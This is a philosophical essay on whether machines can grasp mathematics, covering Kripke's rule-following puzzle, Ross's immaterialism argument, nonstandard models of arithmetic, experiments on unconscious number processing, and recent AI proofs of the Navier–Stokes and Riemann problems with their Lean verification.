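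Engineers can look inside a machine, but what they find may not settle which function it is meant to compute. An adding circuit might store each number as eight 0s and 1s, so that the largest it can hold is 255. Given 200 and 100, it loses the leading binary digit of the sum and returns 44, which is 300 minus 256. Some programmers would call this an error. Others rely on it because they want addition that starts again from 0 at 256. The wiring is the same in both cases, and nothing in it settles whether 44 is a mistake.

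Kripke makes a similar point about breakdowns. If a wire melts and a machine gives 5 for 68 plus 57, we call this a malfunction because we assume the machine is for adding. So we still have to answer Popper's question about what a faulty computer falls short of. We can ask the designer, but then we need to know what makes the designer's intention an intention about addition.

Holub (2020), in *Understanding, Expression and Unwelcome Logic*, points out that a Turing machine is a mathematical object, like a number, and that asking whether one could be conscious makes no more sense than asking whether a large number could. A Turing machine cannot break down, and its table of rules fixes what it does with every input. But it is hard to say which table a physical device is following, and Holub thinks extracting one from a device or a brain is close to hopeless.

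### Ross's argument that thinking is not physical

Kripke's puzzle seems to apply to people and machines alike. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that it applies only to physical things, and that thinking is therefore not wholly physical. The argument has three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

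Formal thinking includes adding, squaring, and inferring B from A and "if A then B". An act of formal thinking is determinate if it is a case of one function and not equally of another, incompatible one.

In support of the first line, Ross says that a person who adds 11 and 11, even just once, is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and the correct sum for any other pair, barring slips. Similarly, an inference is valid only if no inference of the same form, even one that nobody will ever make, leads from truth to falsehood. Reasoning that was equally an instance of an unreliable form would not be valid.

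For the second line of argument, Ross uses a function that gives the sum for the next 10<sup>40</sup> years and one more than the sum after that. Everything a pocket calculator will ever do fits this function as well as it fits addition. The problem would remain even if the calculator ran forever, because two functions could agree on every sum it did and disagree on one it might have done instead. Ross concludes that calculators only simulate adding, "the way puppets walk".

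Ross rejects the view that people, too, only simulate adding, because it would leave us unable to do any logic or mathematics. He also thinks the view defeats itself, since to deny that we ever add, we must have a definite function, addition, in mind. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, adds that if none of our reasoning is really valid, the reasoning behind this view isn't either.

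Ross accepts that his argument applies to brains as well as computers. He allows that thought may need a physical medium, such as speech, but denies that thought consists only of that medium. Unlike the presence argument, his argument does not depend on consciousness. In the Aristotelian tradition that Feser and Ross follow, a dog's sensations and desire for food are material, even though the desire is about the food. The ability to form concepts and reason with them, however, is immaterial. On this view, even a conscious machine would be unable to add.

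### Whether our own thought is determinate

Feser first responds to an objection that Robert Pasnau raised against a similar argument in Aquinas. Thinking about a red car does not make the thought red, so thinking about a determinate function might not make the thought determinate. Feser replies that Ross attributes determinacy to the thinking itself, not only to its object. Ross therefore doesn't infer that the thought is determinate because its object is, but he must then show that human adding is determinate even for numbers no human could ever add.

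Quine and Dennett deny that our thoughts are as definite as Ross claims. It is less clear than he suggests that they refute themselves. Because "adding" names something people do, they can say that people really add, and that calculators do too, even if nothing settles which answer would be right for numbers too large for anyone to add. They can also say what plus and quus are without claiming perfect definiteness. We can tell a heap of sand from a single grain although no exact number of grains makes a heap. Similarly, plus and quus already differ at 68 and 57, where our use of "plus" is clear.

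Ross has a stronger case about validity, because a form of inference that works every time anyone uses it may still be invalid. A critic could say that validity belongs to the forms that logicians study, and that people's reasoning is valid to the extent that those forms describe it. Ross would reply that such reasoning only simulates valid inference. The critic would then have to explain how logicians can think about the forms.

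Kripke offers a different response on Wittgenstein's behalf. There may be no fact that makes the child mean addition, but people can still say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Saying this is useful, for example, when deciding which grocer to trust to count out five apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the serious objection that a rule about when to say this must itself have a definite content. If Kripke's proposal works, it doesn't obviously exclude machines, since people could decide to treat a machine that gave the usual answers as meaning addition.

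### Whether addition is the more natural candidate

David Lewis thought the sceptic's suggestion had a simple answer. To mean addition is to go on in the same way when the numbers get large. To mean quus, the child would have to intend to do something different at 57, and nothing in her amounts to such an intention. Addition is therefore a more natural thing for her to mean. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has one rule for small numbers and another for the rest.

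If Lewis is right, his account applies equally to machines and people. An ordinary calculator has no component that checks whether a number has reached 57, so addition is the better candidate for the calculator too. For the eight-digit circuit, the best candidate might be addition that starts again from 0 at 256, which is also fairly simple and fits every output. This would determine which function the circuit computes, but not whether a programmer should call 44 a mistake.

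Boghossian doubts that the same notion of naturalness could apply to both functions on numbers and the properties in laws of physics. James Shaw, who defends a similar answer, relies instead on the everyday idea that addition is the most regular way to continue the child's earlier sums. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing candidates. This is less worrying, because the child can know that she means addition without knowing what makes that true.

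### Whether the problem is only one of evidence

Perhaps the sceptic has shown only that we cannot tell which function someone means. Dillard (2011) rejects Ross's argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*. According to Feser, one of Dillard's complaints is that the argument confuses a limit on our evidence with an indeterminacy in the physical facts. Feser replies that Kripke and Ross were both talking about the facts, not our evidence, and that Kripke said even an omniscient God could not find the answer among them.

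Feser is right about what they claimed, but whether they proved it depends on what "determine" means. Scott Soames distinguishes two senses. In the first, the physical facts determine what the child means if anyone who knew them all could work it out. In the second, they determine it if nobody could be physically exactly like her, with the same history and surroundings, and mean something else. Kripke gives good reasons to doubt that the facts determine her meaning in the first sense, but they do not rule out the second. Anandi Hattiangadi has argued against the second as well. Still, it would be very strange if a perfect physical duplicate of the child meant quus, and it is reasonable to want a better argument that this is possible than our failure to deduce what she means.

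Feser thinks that meaning addition is a state of its own kind, which nobody can explain in terms of anything else. Ink or smoke is something in its own right before it is a sign, so we can ask what makes it stand for one thing and not another. But Feser says a concept is nothing more than its being about something, so the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. Kripke called this sort of answer desperate and mysterious, and Feser replies that a mystery is better than incoherence.

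Even if Feser is right, it does not follow that the state is immaterial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a philosopher can give up on explaining meaning in other terms without denying that meaning depends on physical facts. The view also leaves open which things can be in such a state, so it gives no separate reason to exclude machines.

### Whether being conscious of addition would help

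A defender of the presence argument would say that the child means addition because addition is present to her consciousness. Kripke doubted that any experience could settle what she means. Even if a special kind of headache came with every use of the plus sign, she could not work out from it whether to answer 125 or 5. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian treats it as a familiar lesson from Wittgenstein that how someone uses a symbol and how it feels to use it cannot, even together, capture what the symbol means.

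The defender can reply that awareness of addition is unlike a headache because it is awareness *of* something. But it is hard to believe that awareness of addition would feel different from awareness of a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to work with. If the two would feel the same, something other than how the experience feels makes it an experience of addition. Perhaps addition is part of the experience, as Chudnoff's account of intuition suggests. The defender would then have to explain why only a conscious state could be related to addition in this way.

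Kripke makes a similar point about Frege's senses. The sense of "plus" might fix the answer to every sum, but a child's mind is finite, and something must still make its contents count as grasping that sense rather than another.

Feser agrees that experience is not enough. Most people form the same mental image of a figure with 1,000 sides, a figure with 1,002 sides and a circle, yet they can easily think about any of the three. He attributes this ability to the intellect, which he distinguishes from sensation and imagery. His defence of Ross therefore does not support step 3, the claim that grasping an abstract object means having it present to consciousness.

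Hannah Ginsborg's view may give experience a larger role. When the child answers 125, she takes the answer to fit what she did before, without needing to consult a rule. Ginsborg thinks that meaning addition consists in being disposed to give such answers and to regard them as fitting. A pocket calculator presumably doesn't regard its outputs as fitting or unfitting. But the sceptic can raise the same problem for these judgments, because the child can only ever judge finitely many answers, and more than one function agrees with those.

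### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

A similar problem arises about which objects someone means by "the numbers". Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. The theory is *first-order*, meaning that it can generalise about numbers but not about collections of them, so its induction covers only the properties that its formulas can express.

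A *model* of the axioms is any collection of things for which they are true. The ordinary numbers are one model, but there are others. We can show this by adding a new name, *c*, and an endless list of axioms: *c* is greater than 0, greater than 1, greater than 2, and so on. A proof of a contradiction would have finitely many lines, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms, and we could make those true by letting *c* be a large enough ordinary number. The original and new axioms are therefore consistent together. Gödel proved that every consistent first-order theory has a model, and in any model of these axioms, *c* is greater than every ordinary number.

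These *nonstandard* models contain many extra numbers, such as *c* + 1, *c* − 1 and 2*c*. Each is odd or even and has a prime factor, because the axioms prove this of every number greater than 1. Adding every truth of arithmetic to the axioms would not remove the extra numbers, because the same reasoning would still apply. So even if everything a machine proved were true of the ordinary numbers, it would all also be true in a model with extra ones. Structuralists can't dismiss this as they dismissed the question of which sets the numbers are, because a nonstandard model has a different structure from the ordinary numbers.

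Defining the numbers as what one reaches from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times presupposes the numbers, because "finitely many" means as many as some ordinary number. *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Quinon, 2020) describes a similar difficulty with *second-order* axioms, which do exclude the extra numbers by applying induction to every collection of numbers. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing", and first-order axioms for sets have unintended models too.

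Stanisław Krajewski, whose work Quinon discusses, denies that we must understand something no machine could learn just because we plainly know which numbers we mean. That would follow only if we had learned the concept from something unavailable to machines, but a child's teachers also give her a finite number of rules and examples.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

In 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum found an important difference between the ordinary numbers and the nonstandard models. Suppose a nonstandard model is *countable*, so that we can label everything in it with the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on. Tennenbaum proved that no program can take the labels of any two things in the model and return the label of their sum. No program can do it for their product either. For addition, the proof goes roughly as follows:

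1. Number all the programs, and give each program its own number as input. Some print 0 and stop, some print 1 and stop, and the rest do something else or run for ever.
2. Peano arithmetic proves that for every number *n* there is a number *d* that records which of the first *n* programs print 0 and stop within *n* steps. For example, *d* could be a product of primes that includes the *i*th prime just when program *i* is one of them.
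3. In a nonstandard model, let *n* be an extra number. It is greater than every ordinary number, so any program on our list that ever stops does so within *n* steps. The *i*th prime therefore divides *d* if program *i* prints 0, and does not divide *d* if program *i* prints 1.
4. Suppose a program could add the labels. It could then find out whether the *i*th prime, *p*, divides *d*. It would go through the labels one at a time, add together *p* copies of the thing each label stands for, and see whether adding 0, 1, 2 or anything up to *p* − 1 gave *d*. The search would always end, because the axioms guarantee a quotient and a remainder.
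5. So we could write a program S that, given *i*, prints 1 if the *i*th prime divides *d* and 0 if it doesn't. Now give S its own number. If it prints 1, then by line 3 the corresponding prime does not divide *d*, so S should have printed 0. If it prints 0, the prime does divide *d*, so S should have printed 1. There is no such program, and so no program can add the labels.

Computational structuralists, such as Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten, use Tennenbaum's theorem to say what the ordinary numbers are. They think of numbers as things one can calculate with. If we accept the first-order axioms of arithmetic and also require that a program could do the addition and multiplication, the theorem excludes every countable model with extra numbers. This would suit functionalists well, because it would mean that the ability to calculate, which children and machines share, can single out the ordinary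 numbers when no list of theorems can.

### Whether "computable" assumes the ordinary numbers

Critics reply that the account is circular. A function is computable if some program always produces its value after finitely many steps, and "finitely many" means that the number of steps is an ordinary number. Someone whose idea of finiteness included the extra numbers would also allow computations whose number of steps is one of those extra numbers, and so would count addition in a nonstandard model as computable.

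Quinon raises the same problem about notation. Turing machines work on symbols, so we have to say which ways of writing numbers they may use. Suppose someone invents a notation that gives even numerals to programs that stop and odd numerals to those that never do. A machine could then determine whether a program would stop by checking the last digit of its numeral, although Turing proved that no program can do this. Ruling out the notation because nobody could compute its numerals would be circular, since computability is the concept we were trying to define.

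Quinon thinks that we can only decide, more or less arbitrarily, which meaning of "computable" we intend. A computational structuralist could reply that people learn to calculate long before they can define the word, and that this practice fixes its meaning. This seems a better answer, because a definition has to use words that somebody already understands. But any practice is finite, and Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it practice at adding and not at some other operation that gives different results for larger numbers. So even with Tennenbaum's theorem, we can say which numbers someone is thinking about only if we can say which function they are computing, which is as hard to say about a child as about a calculator.

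## Whether mathematical thought can be unconscious

Step 3 of the presence argument states that grasping an abstract object means having it present to consciousness. If so, a number should have no effect on someone's thinking while they are unaware of it. Many mathematicians have told stories that suggest otherwise. In a 1908 lecture, Henri Poincaré recalled working as a young man on what he called Fuchsian functions. He had put the work aside to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation, felt certain he was right, and checked the result when he got home.

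Jacques Hadamard collected such reports in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945) and added one of his own. A noise woke him suddenly, and he found he had the solution to a problem he had long been working on, by a route he had not tried.

Poincaré inferred that his mind had been working on the problem without his knowing. His story is weak evidence for this. He told it more than twenty-five years later, and people are more likely to remember the sudden ideas that worked than the ones that didn't. He admitted that ideas that came to him in bed could feel just as certain and turn out to be wrong. He might also have thought about the problem for a few seconds at a time during the excursion and forgotten doing so. Or the break might have helped only because it let him forget a bad approach. Hadamard thought this could not explain cases like Poincaré's, but there is no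 way to check now.

Poincaré's own explanation does little to undermine step 3. He said that unconscious work never supplies the result of a long calculation that follows fixed rules, only an idea that one then has to work out. He suspected that ideas combine unconsciously, more or less blindly, and that we become aware only of the combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty. If so, he may have grasped nothing new until he reached the omnibus.

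### An unseen numeral

In an experiment, researchers at least know what a person was exposed to and when. Most experiments on unconscious thought use *priming*, in which one stimulus affects the response to the next. For example, *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes a reader who sees the word "river" and then takes "bank" to mean a riverside. In *masked* priming, the first stimulus appears between meaningless patterns, so briefly that people usually say they saw nothing.

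In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested whether people process the meaning of numbers they have not consciously seen. Participants pressed one button if a visible number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each visible number, a hidden 1, 4, 6 or 9 appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters. The twelve participants answered 24 milliseconds faster, on average, when both numbers were on the same side of 5. The effect also appeared when one number was a digit and the other a word, so it did not depend on the two looking alike. Separate groups of six and seven people tried to detect the hidden numbers or tell them from random letters. They were right 54 to 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers concluded that people do process the meaning of such numbers.

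In *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing* (2003), Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues tested whether hidden numbers have an effect only because participants have learned to associate a shape, such as "6", with a button. They asked people whether two-digit numbers were larger or smaller than 55. Hidden numbers had an effect even if they never appeared among the visible ones, so participants could not have learned a response to them during the experiment.

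Dehaene's team also faces a statistical problem that is harder to answer. The team compared an average over thousands of reaction times with people's guesses about one hidden number at a time. The average could show a clear effect while the guesses looked like chance, even if both relied on the same small amount of information. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, explain this with birth weights. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average, and the difference is unmistakable with 3,000 of each, but guesses about a single baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time.

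To compare the two fairly, Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, repeated the experiment with 24 people and found a priming effect of 12 milliseconds. They then used each reaction time to guess whether the hidden and visible numbers were on the same side of 5, choosing "same side" if the time was in the faster half of that person's times and "different sides" otherwise. These guesses were right 54.9% of the time, as were the participants' own guesses about whether the hidden number was larger than 5. The team also reanalysed 15 influential priming studies, which had claimed in 44 comparisons that reaction times revealed more than people could report. Only eight of the comparisons clearly supported this.

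Zerweck and colleagues found a priming effect of 11 milliseconds in 18 people, and then varied the brightness and duration of the hidden numbers in two further experiments. Reaction times never contained more information about the hidden number than people's guesses did. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of unconscious number processing. This conclusion is a little too strong, because it treats a correct guess as a sign of consciousness, and someone might guess right 55% of the time without having seen anything. The priming effect is well established, but it is uncertain whether the faint information behind it was conscious.

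### Unseen sums

*Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (Sklar, Levy and colleagues, 2012) makes the much bolder claim that people can solve sums without knowing they have seen them. The researchers showed a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye for up to two seconds, while showing rapidly changing letters to the other. The letters dominate what people experience, so the sum often stays invisible. Participants then read aloud a visible number. If they had unconsciously solved 9 − 3 − 4, they should have been slightly quicker to say "two" than "three".

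Participants were faster for subtraction. Of the 42 people in the first of these experiments, the researchers excluded 21 who could tell better than chance whether the first digit of a hidden sum was odd or even, and four who reported noticing something. From the remaining 17, they estimated an advantage of about 15 milliseconds for someone whose answers about the digit were at chance. They found an effect for subtraction again in a second experiment, which used shorter exposures and had 65 people before exclusions. Neither experiment found an effect for addition, although addition is easier. A third experiment, using sums of two numbers such as 8 + 7, did find an effect for addition, but on errors. When participants checked a visible sum, they made mistakes on 3.2% of trials if the hidden sum had the same answer and 4.4% if it didn't.

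Excluding people in this way can produce the false effect it is meant to prevent. The awareness test in the first experiment had 64 questions. Someone who could see just enough to get 36 right would look the same as someone who was guessing, and would stay in the sample. Shanks (2017), in *Regressive research*, argues that a group chosen for its low scores on such a test will include people who scored low by bad luck and can see more than their scores suggest. These people might have been quicker because they had glimpsed the sums.

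Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data from Sklar's team. When they considered addition and subtraction together and accounted for some numbers being quicker to read aloud than others, the best-fitting statistical model included no effect of the hidden answers. Moors told Retraction Watch (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017) that the evidence was much weaker than they had thought.

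In 2016 Andrew Karpinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 people and reported the opposite pattern, with an effect for addition but none for subtraction. Moors and Hesselmann asked for the data and noticed a problem, and Karpinski found that he had calculated the average response times incorrectly. After the correction, both effects were close to zero, and he retracted the paper. *A direct replication* (Karpinski, Briggs and Yale, 2019), a new version of the paper, did report unconscious subtraction, though it acknowledges that the effect is weak. Its abstract gives the sample as 94 people. Moors and Hesselmann published a critical reply.

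In 2012 François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people were quicker to recognise a visible 5 as a number after being exposed to the hidden word "add" and then to a hidden 2 and 3. This would mean that people had unconsciously read an instruction, followed it and done the sum. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, tested this claim in two experiments, each with 126 people in the final sample and three times as many trials per person as the original, and found no effect in either. With the results combined, the data were about eight times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In the second experiment, people who said they had seen nothing could still pick out the hidden word 58% of the time, so they may have had some awareness of it, but they still showed no sign of adding the numbers.

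Tal and Mudrik say they don't know which step failed. People might be able to add hidden numbers but not follow a hidden instruction. They also cite an experiment in which Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene found that people could perform one simple operation on a hidden digit but could not use its result in a second. However, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reported in 2024 that people do combine two hidden numbers. In that experiment, which tested comparison rather than calculation, whether the hidden numbers were on the same side of 5 affected how participants answered the same question about two visible ones.

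### What hiding a numeral can test

Responding to the size of a number, calculating with it and understanding a proof about it are very different tasks. There is fair evidence that people can do the first with a number they are barely aware of, if they are aware of it at all. The evidence that people can calculate unconsciously is poor, and the largest tests found no sign of it. No one has shown that people can understand a proof they are not aware of seeing. It is hard to imagine how anyone would test this, since even the proof that there is no largest prime takes more than two seconds to read.

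However, these experiments hide the numeral, whereas step 3 is about whether the number is present to consciousness while someone thinks. Poincaré had consciously studied his functions for weeks before his excursion. The failure of a faint flash to start a calculation doesn't show that a calculation started consciously must stay conscious. An adult who hears "seven plus five" usually thinks of "twelve" without being aware of any steps in between. This ordinary case shows that some of the work goes on outside awareness, though she is aware of the question and the answer.

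A defender of step 3 could also deny that the people in Dehaene's experiment grasped the hidden 6. Perhaps the numeral only triggered a response conditioned by years of practice, and people think about the number only when they see the numeral consciously. This is a reasonable reply, but the response depended on the size of the number, occurred with both digits and number words, and extended to numbers that people had not seen during the experiment. If that is not enough for grasping a number, the defender has to say what else is needed, and answering "consciousness" would assume what step 3 was supposed to establish.

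### Searle's connection principle

In 1990 Searle argued for a link between thought and consciousness that allows for unconscious thoughts. According to his *connection principle*, a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become so. He began from a point that Husserl had also made, that we always think of a thing in some particular way. For example, the pupil thinks of 97 as the 25th prime and not as the largest prime below 100.

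A person who believes that 97 is the 25th prime still believes it during dreamless sleep. According to Searle, nothing is going on in her then except the activity of neurons, and no description of neurons specifies one way of thinking of 97 rather than another. He concluded that her belief represents 97 as the 25th prime only because her brain can produce a conscious thought with that content.

The masked numerals are consistent with this principle, because participants would have seen them if they had stayed on the screen a little longer. Processes that nobody can become aware of are harder to reconcile with it. People take longer to say that 6 is larger than 5 than that 9 is larger than 2. Psychologists often explain this by saying that the brain represents the sizes of the two numbers and compares them, and that close sizes are harder to tell apart. We can notice that we are slower, but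 not the comparison itself. On Searle's view, the comparison therefore only works as if it were about numbers, just as a plant turns towards the sun as if it wanted light.

Many cognitive scientists think this rejects a good explanation. Nothing explains the slower answers better than the fact that 6 is only one more than 5. It seems arbitrary to say that this explanation is literally about numbers only if the person could become aware of the process. Searle could reply that an explanation may mention numbers even if the brain process isn't about them. We use numbers to explain why thirteen tiles won't form a rectangle, though the tiles aren't about numbers.

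A functionalist can challenge an earlier step in the argument. The sleeping pupil's brain is also able to make her answer "25" if someone wakes her and asks how many primes there are up to 97, and to leave her puzzled if they ask for the position of the largest prime below 100. If an ability to produce conscious thoughts can give a neural state its content, it is unclear why an ability to produce these answers, and the reasoning behind them, could not. Searle thought that behaviour is only evidence of what someone means. But Kripke's puzzle about addition suggests that conscious experience doesn't determine meaning either, so the limits of behaviour don't show that content depends on consciousness.

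### Whether unconscious thoughts borrow their content

Another defence concedes that unconscious states can be about numbers, but only because of earlier conscious thought. Dehaene's account of his own results is somewhat similar. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes participants consciously preparing a series of mental steps when they hear the instructions, then applying those steps unconsciously to the hidden number. They had also learned what "6" means years earlier, presumably consciously.

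Greenwald and colleagues showed only that the effect does not depend on learning during the experiment. Their participants had met those two-digit numbers, or at least the digits in them, many times before. The defence is therefore consistent with all the experimental results so far, but also with almost any result such experiments could produce, because every participant is a conscious person who was taught about numbers at school.

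Even if people learned something consciously, consciousness may not have given it its content. A child usually learns to recite "one, two, three" before understanding that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted. She is conscious of the words throughout, but what she can do with them changes. A functionalist would say that the practice gave the words their meaning and that the child happened to be conscious while she practised. Anyone who holds that consciousness was necessary needs a reason to think that the practice would not have been enough.

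Borrowing also makes it harder to exclude machines. If an unconscious state can be about 97 because of someone's earlier conscious thought, a program's states might borrow their content from the people who wrote its axioms or its training text. The defender will say that the participant borrows from her own past, while the program borrows from other people and so has only derived aboutness. Their histories do differ, but once the participant's unconscious state has its content, that content affects her answers without any help from consciousness. The defender still has to explain why where the content came from should matter to whether she understands.

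### Whether understanding has an experience of its own

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the same French news broadcast. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem very different. Strawson thinks the difference is that Jacques has an experience of understanding in addition to hearing the sounds. Chudnoff gives a mathematical example, the claim that if *a* is less than 1, then 2 − 2*a* is greater than 0. A person may read this without seeing whether it is true, and then, with the same words on the page, see that it is true because 2*a* must be less than 2.

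Sceptics such as Michael Tye and Briggs Wright accept that something changes in cases like these, but attribute the change to more ordinary experiences. In their view, Jacques hears the stream of sound divided into words, says some of them to himself and pictures what the newsreader describes. A person who sees that 2*a* is less than 2 may picture a line, or feel relieved.

Hadamard's book contains a useful test of this explanation. He described the pictures that came to him as he went through the proof that there is a prime larger than 11:

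| Step in the proof | What Hadamard pictured |
|---|---|
| Take the primes up to 11 | A confused mass |
| Multiply them together | A point some way from the mass |
| Add 1 | A second point just beyond the first |
| Take a prime that divides the result | A place between the mass and the first point |

Hadamard thought the pictures helped him hold the whole argument together, but nothing in them represents division or being prime. The last picture doesn't fit the example, because the product is 2,310 and 2,311 is itself prime, so the new prime is at the second point. Someone could have the same pictures without understanding the proof. If Hadamard experienced only these pictures, his understanding was not an experience. Strawson could fairly answer that Hadamard also experienced the understanding itself and left it out of his account.

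David Pitt argued in 2004 that every conscious thought must have its own distinctive experience. I can tell, without working it out, that I am thinking that 97 is prime and not that 89 is. Pitt says I could not do this unless the two thoughts felt different. Joseph Levine replies that the mind may be built so that thinking that 97 is prime reliably leads to the belief that one is thinking it. McCarthy's robot, which keeps a journal of its own beliefs, could distinguish its thoughts about 97 from its thoughts about 89 in this way. Pitt would not count that as the kind of knowledge he had in mind, but he would then have to show that people have more than the robot does, which is what his argument was meant to establish.

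Strawson seems right that understanding often feels like something, but step 3 requires the stronger claim that nobody can understand without such an experience. A mathematician who has used the distributive law ten thousand times probably feels nothing in particular when she uses it again, yet she understands it better than a student who has just seen why it holds. Chudnoff's account of intuition and Husserl's account of fulfilment are both compatible with this example.

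Long proofs raise a similar difficulty. A mathematician who understands a hundred-page proof is conscious of perhaps a few lines at any moment. Her understanding must therefore consist partly in her ability to recover the rest of the argument, identify the key lemma, and repair a gap if someone points one out. It may be an ability to have further conscious experiences, but it is not itself a conscious experience.

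### What remains of step 3

People go on understanding mathematics when they are not thinking about it. We should therefore give up the strictest version of step 3, which holds that a person grasps an abstract object only while it is present to consciousness. The sleeping pupil and the hundred-page proof are better reasons to give it up than any of the priming experiments.

A weaker version holds that only a subject capable of conscious mathematical thought can grasp abstract objects, and that the subject's unconscious states count as grasping them because they are connected with that thought. Popper similarly held that abstract objects act only through a mind, which he thought could be partly unconscious, but the weaker version also requires a capacity for consciousness. All the evidence is compatible with this version, and would be even if the evidence for unconscious subtraction became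 convincing. But it is equally compatible with functionalism. Every subject in these experiments had both consciousness and the relevant abilities, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters.

If the weaker version is true, a machine that could never be conscious does not understand mathematics. This does not settle which machines could be conscious, so a computational functionalist can accept the weaker version and still expect a suitably organised computer to be conscious. The case against machines therefore now depends on step 4.

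The weaker version also has an odd consequence. Suppose surgeons replace the part of the pupil's brain that stores her multiplication tables with a chip that does the same job, and she can still bring to mind that seven eights are fifty-six. The chip's states are about numbers because they are connected with her conscious thought. If the surgeons take the chip out and connect it to a screen, it gives the same answers by the same steps, but its states are no longer about anything, except in the way that written numerals are. Searle would accept this, and it is not absurd, since the vending machine's states also changed their meaning when it moved to Panama. But it means that the difference between the two cases lies entirely outside the chip.

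## What theorem-proving AI shows about understanding

Twentieth-century philosophers who argued about machines and mathematics mostly had to imagine the machines. As recently as the spring of 2025, real machines still had modest abilities. Researchers had tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and it slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By the end of November 2026, AI systems had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

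The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. People at the company gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, passed useful ideas between groups, and moved more agents to the problem after a smaller group solved a related one about fluids without viscosity. Their role was more managerial than mathematical, although the agents could draw on the work of human mathematicians in a stored copy of the internet.

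The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at inputs with real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, the standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that such errors grow only a little faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

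### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's letter describing who did what.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on the fact that a polynomial can have the same zero several times, as (*x* − 1)³ has the zero 1 three times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. At Alpöge's direction, Alpöge and Claude worked on combining two ideas in a simplified setting. Alpöge then found a more realistic problem where the combination might also work. This led them to consider chains of *theta lifts*, an advanced construction in number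 theory, with each link imitating one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links to study the primes up to X, so a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he is not impartial. But he also credits himself with a substantial part of the work, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The Quanta report contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous result, but Navier–Stokes is better evidence of what machines can do without a mathematician's ideas at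 each stage.

### How people checked it

Alpöge published no paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

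- **Is the statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement?** A proof could cheat by redefining a key term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched what Alpöge had proved.
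- **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these programs needed less than 28 minutes. Another reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once he raised the limit. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends on 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas, and that the only axioms it uses are Lean's three standard ones.

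The checking programs are like the woman who adds with unfamiliar marks. They check all those lemmas by form alone, and nobody thinks they understand the zeta function. Once they accept the proof, we can be certain that the theorem is true, but they would also have accepted the same proof from a mathematician or an extraordinarily lucky random search.

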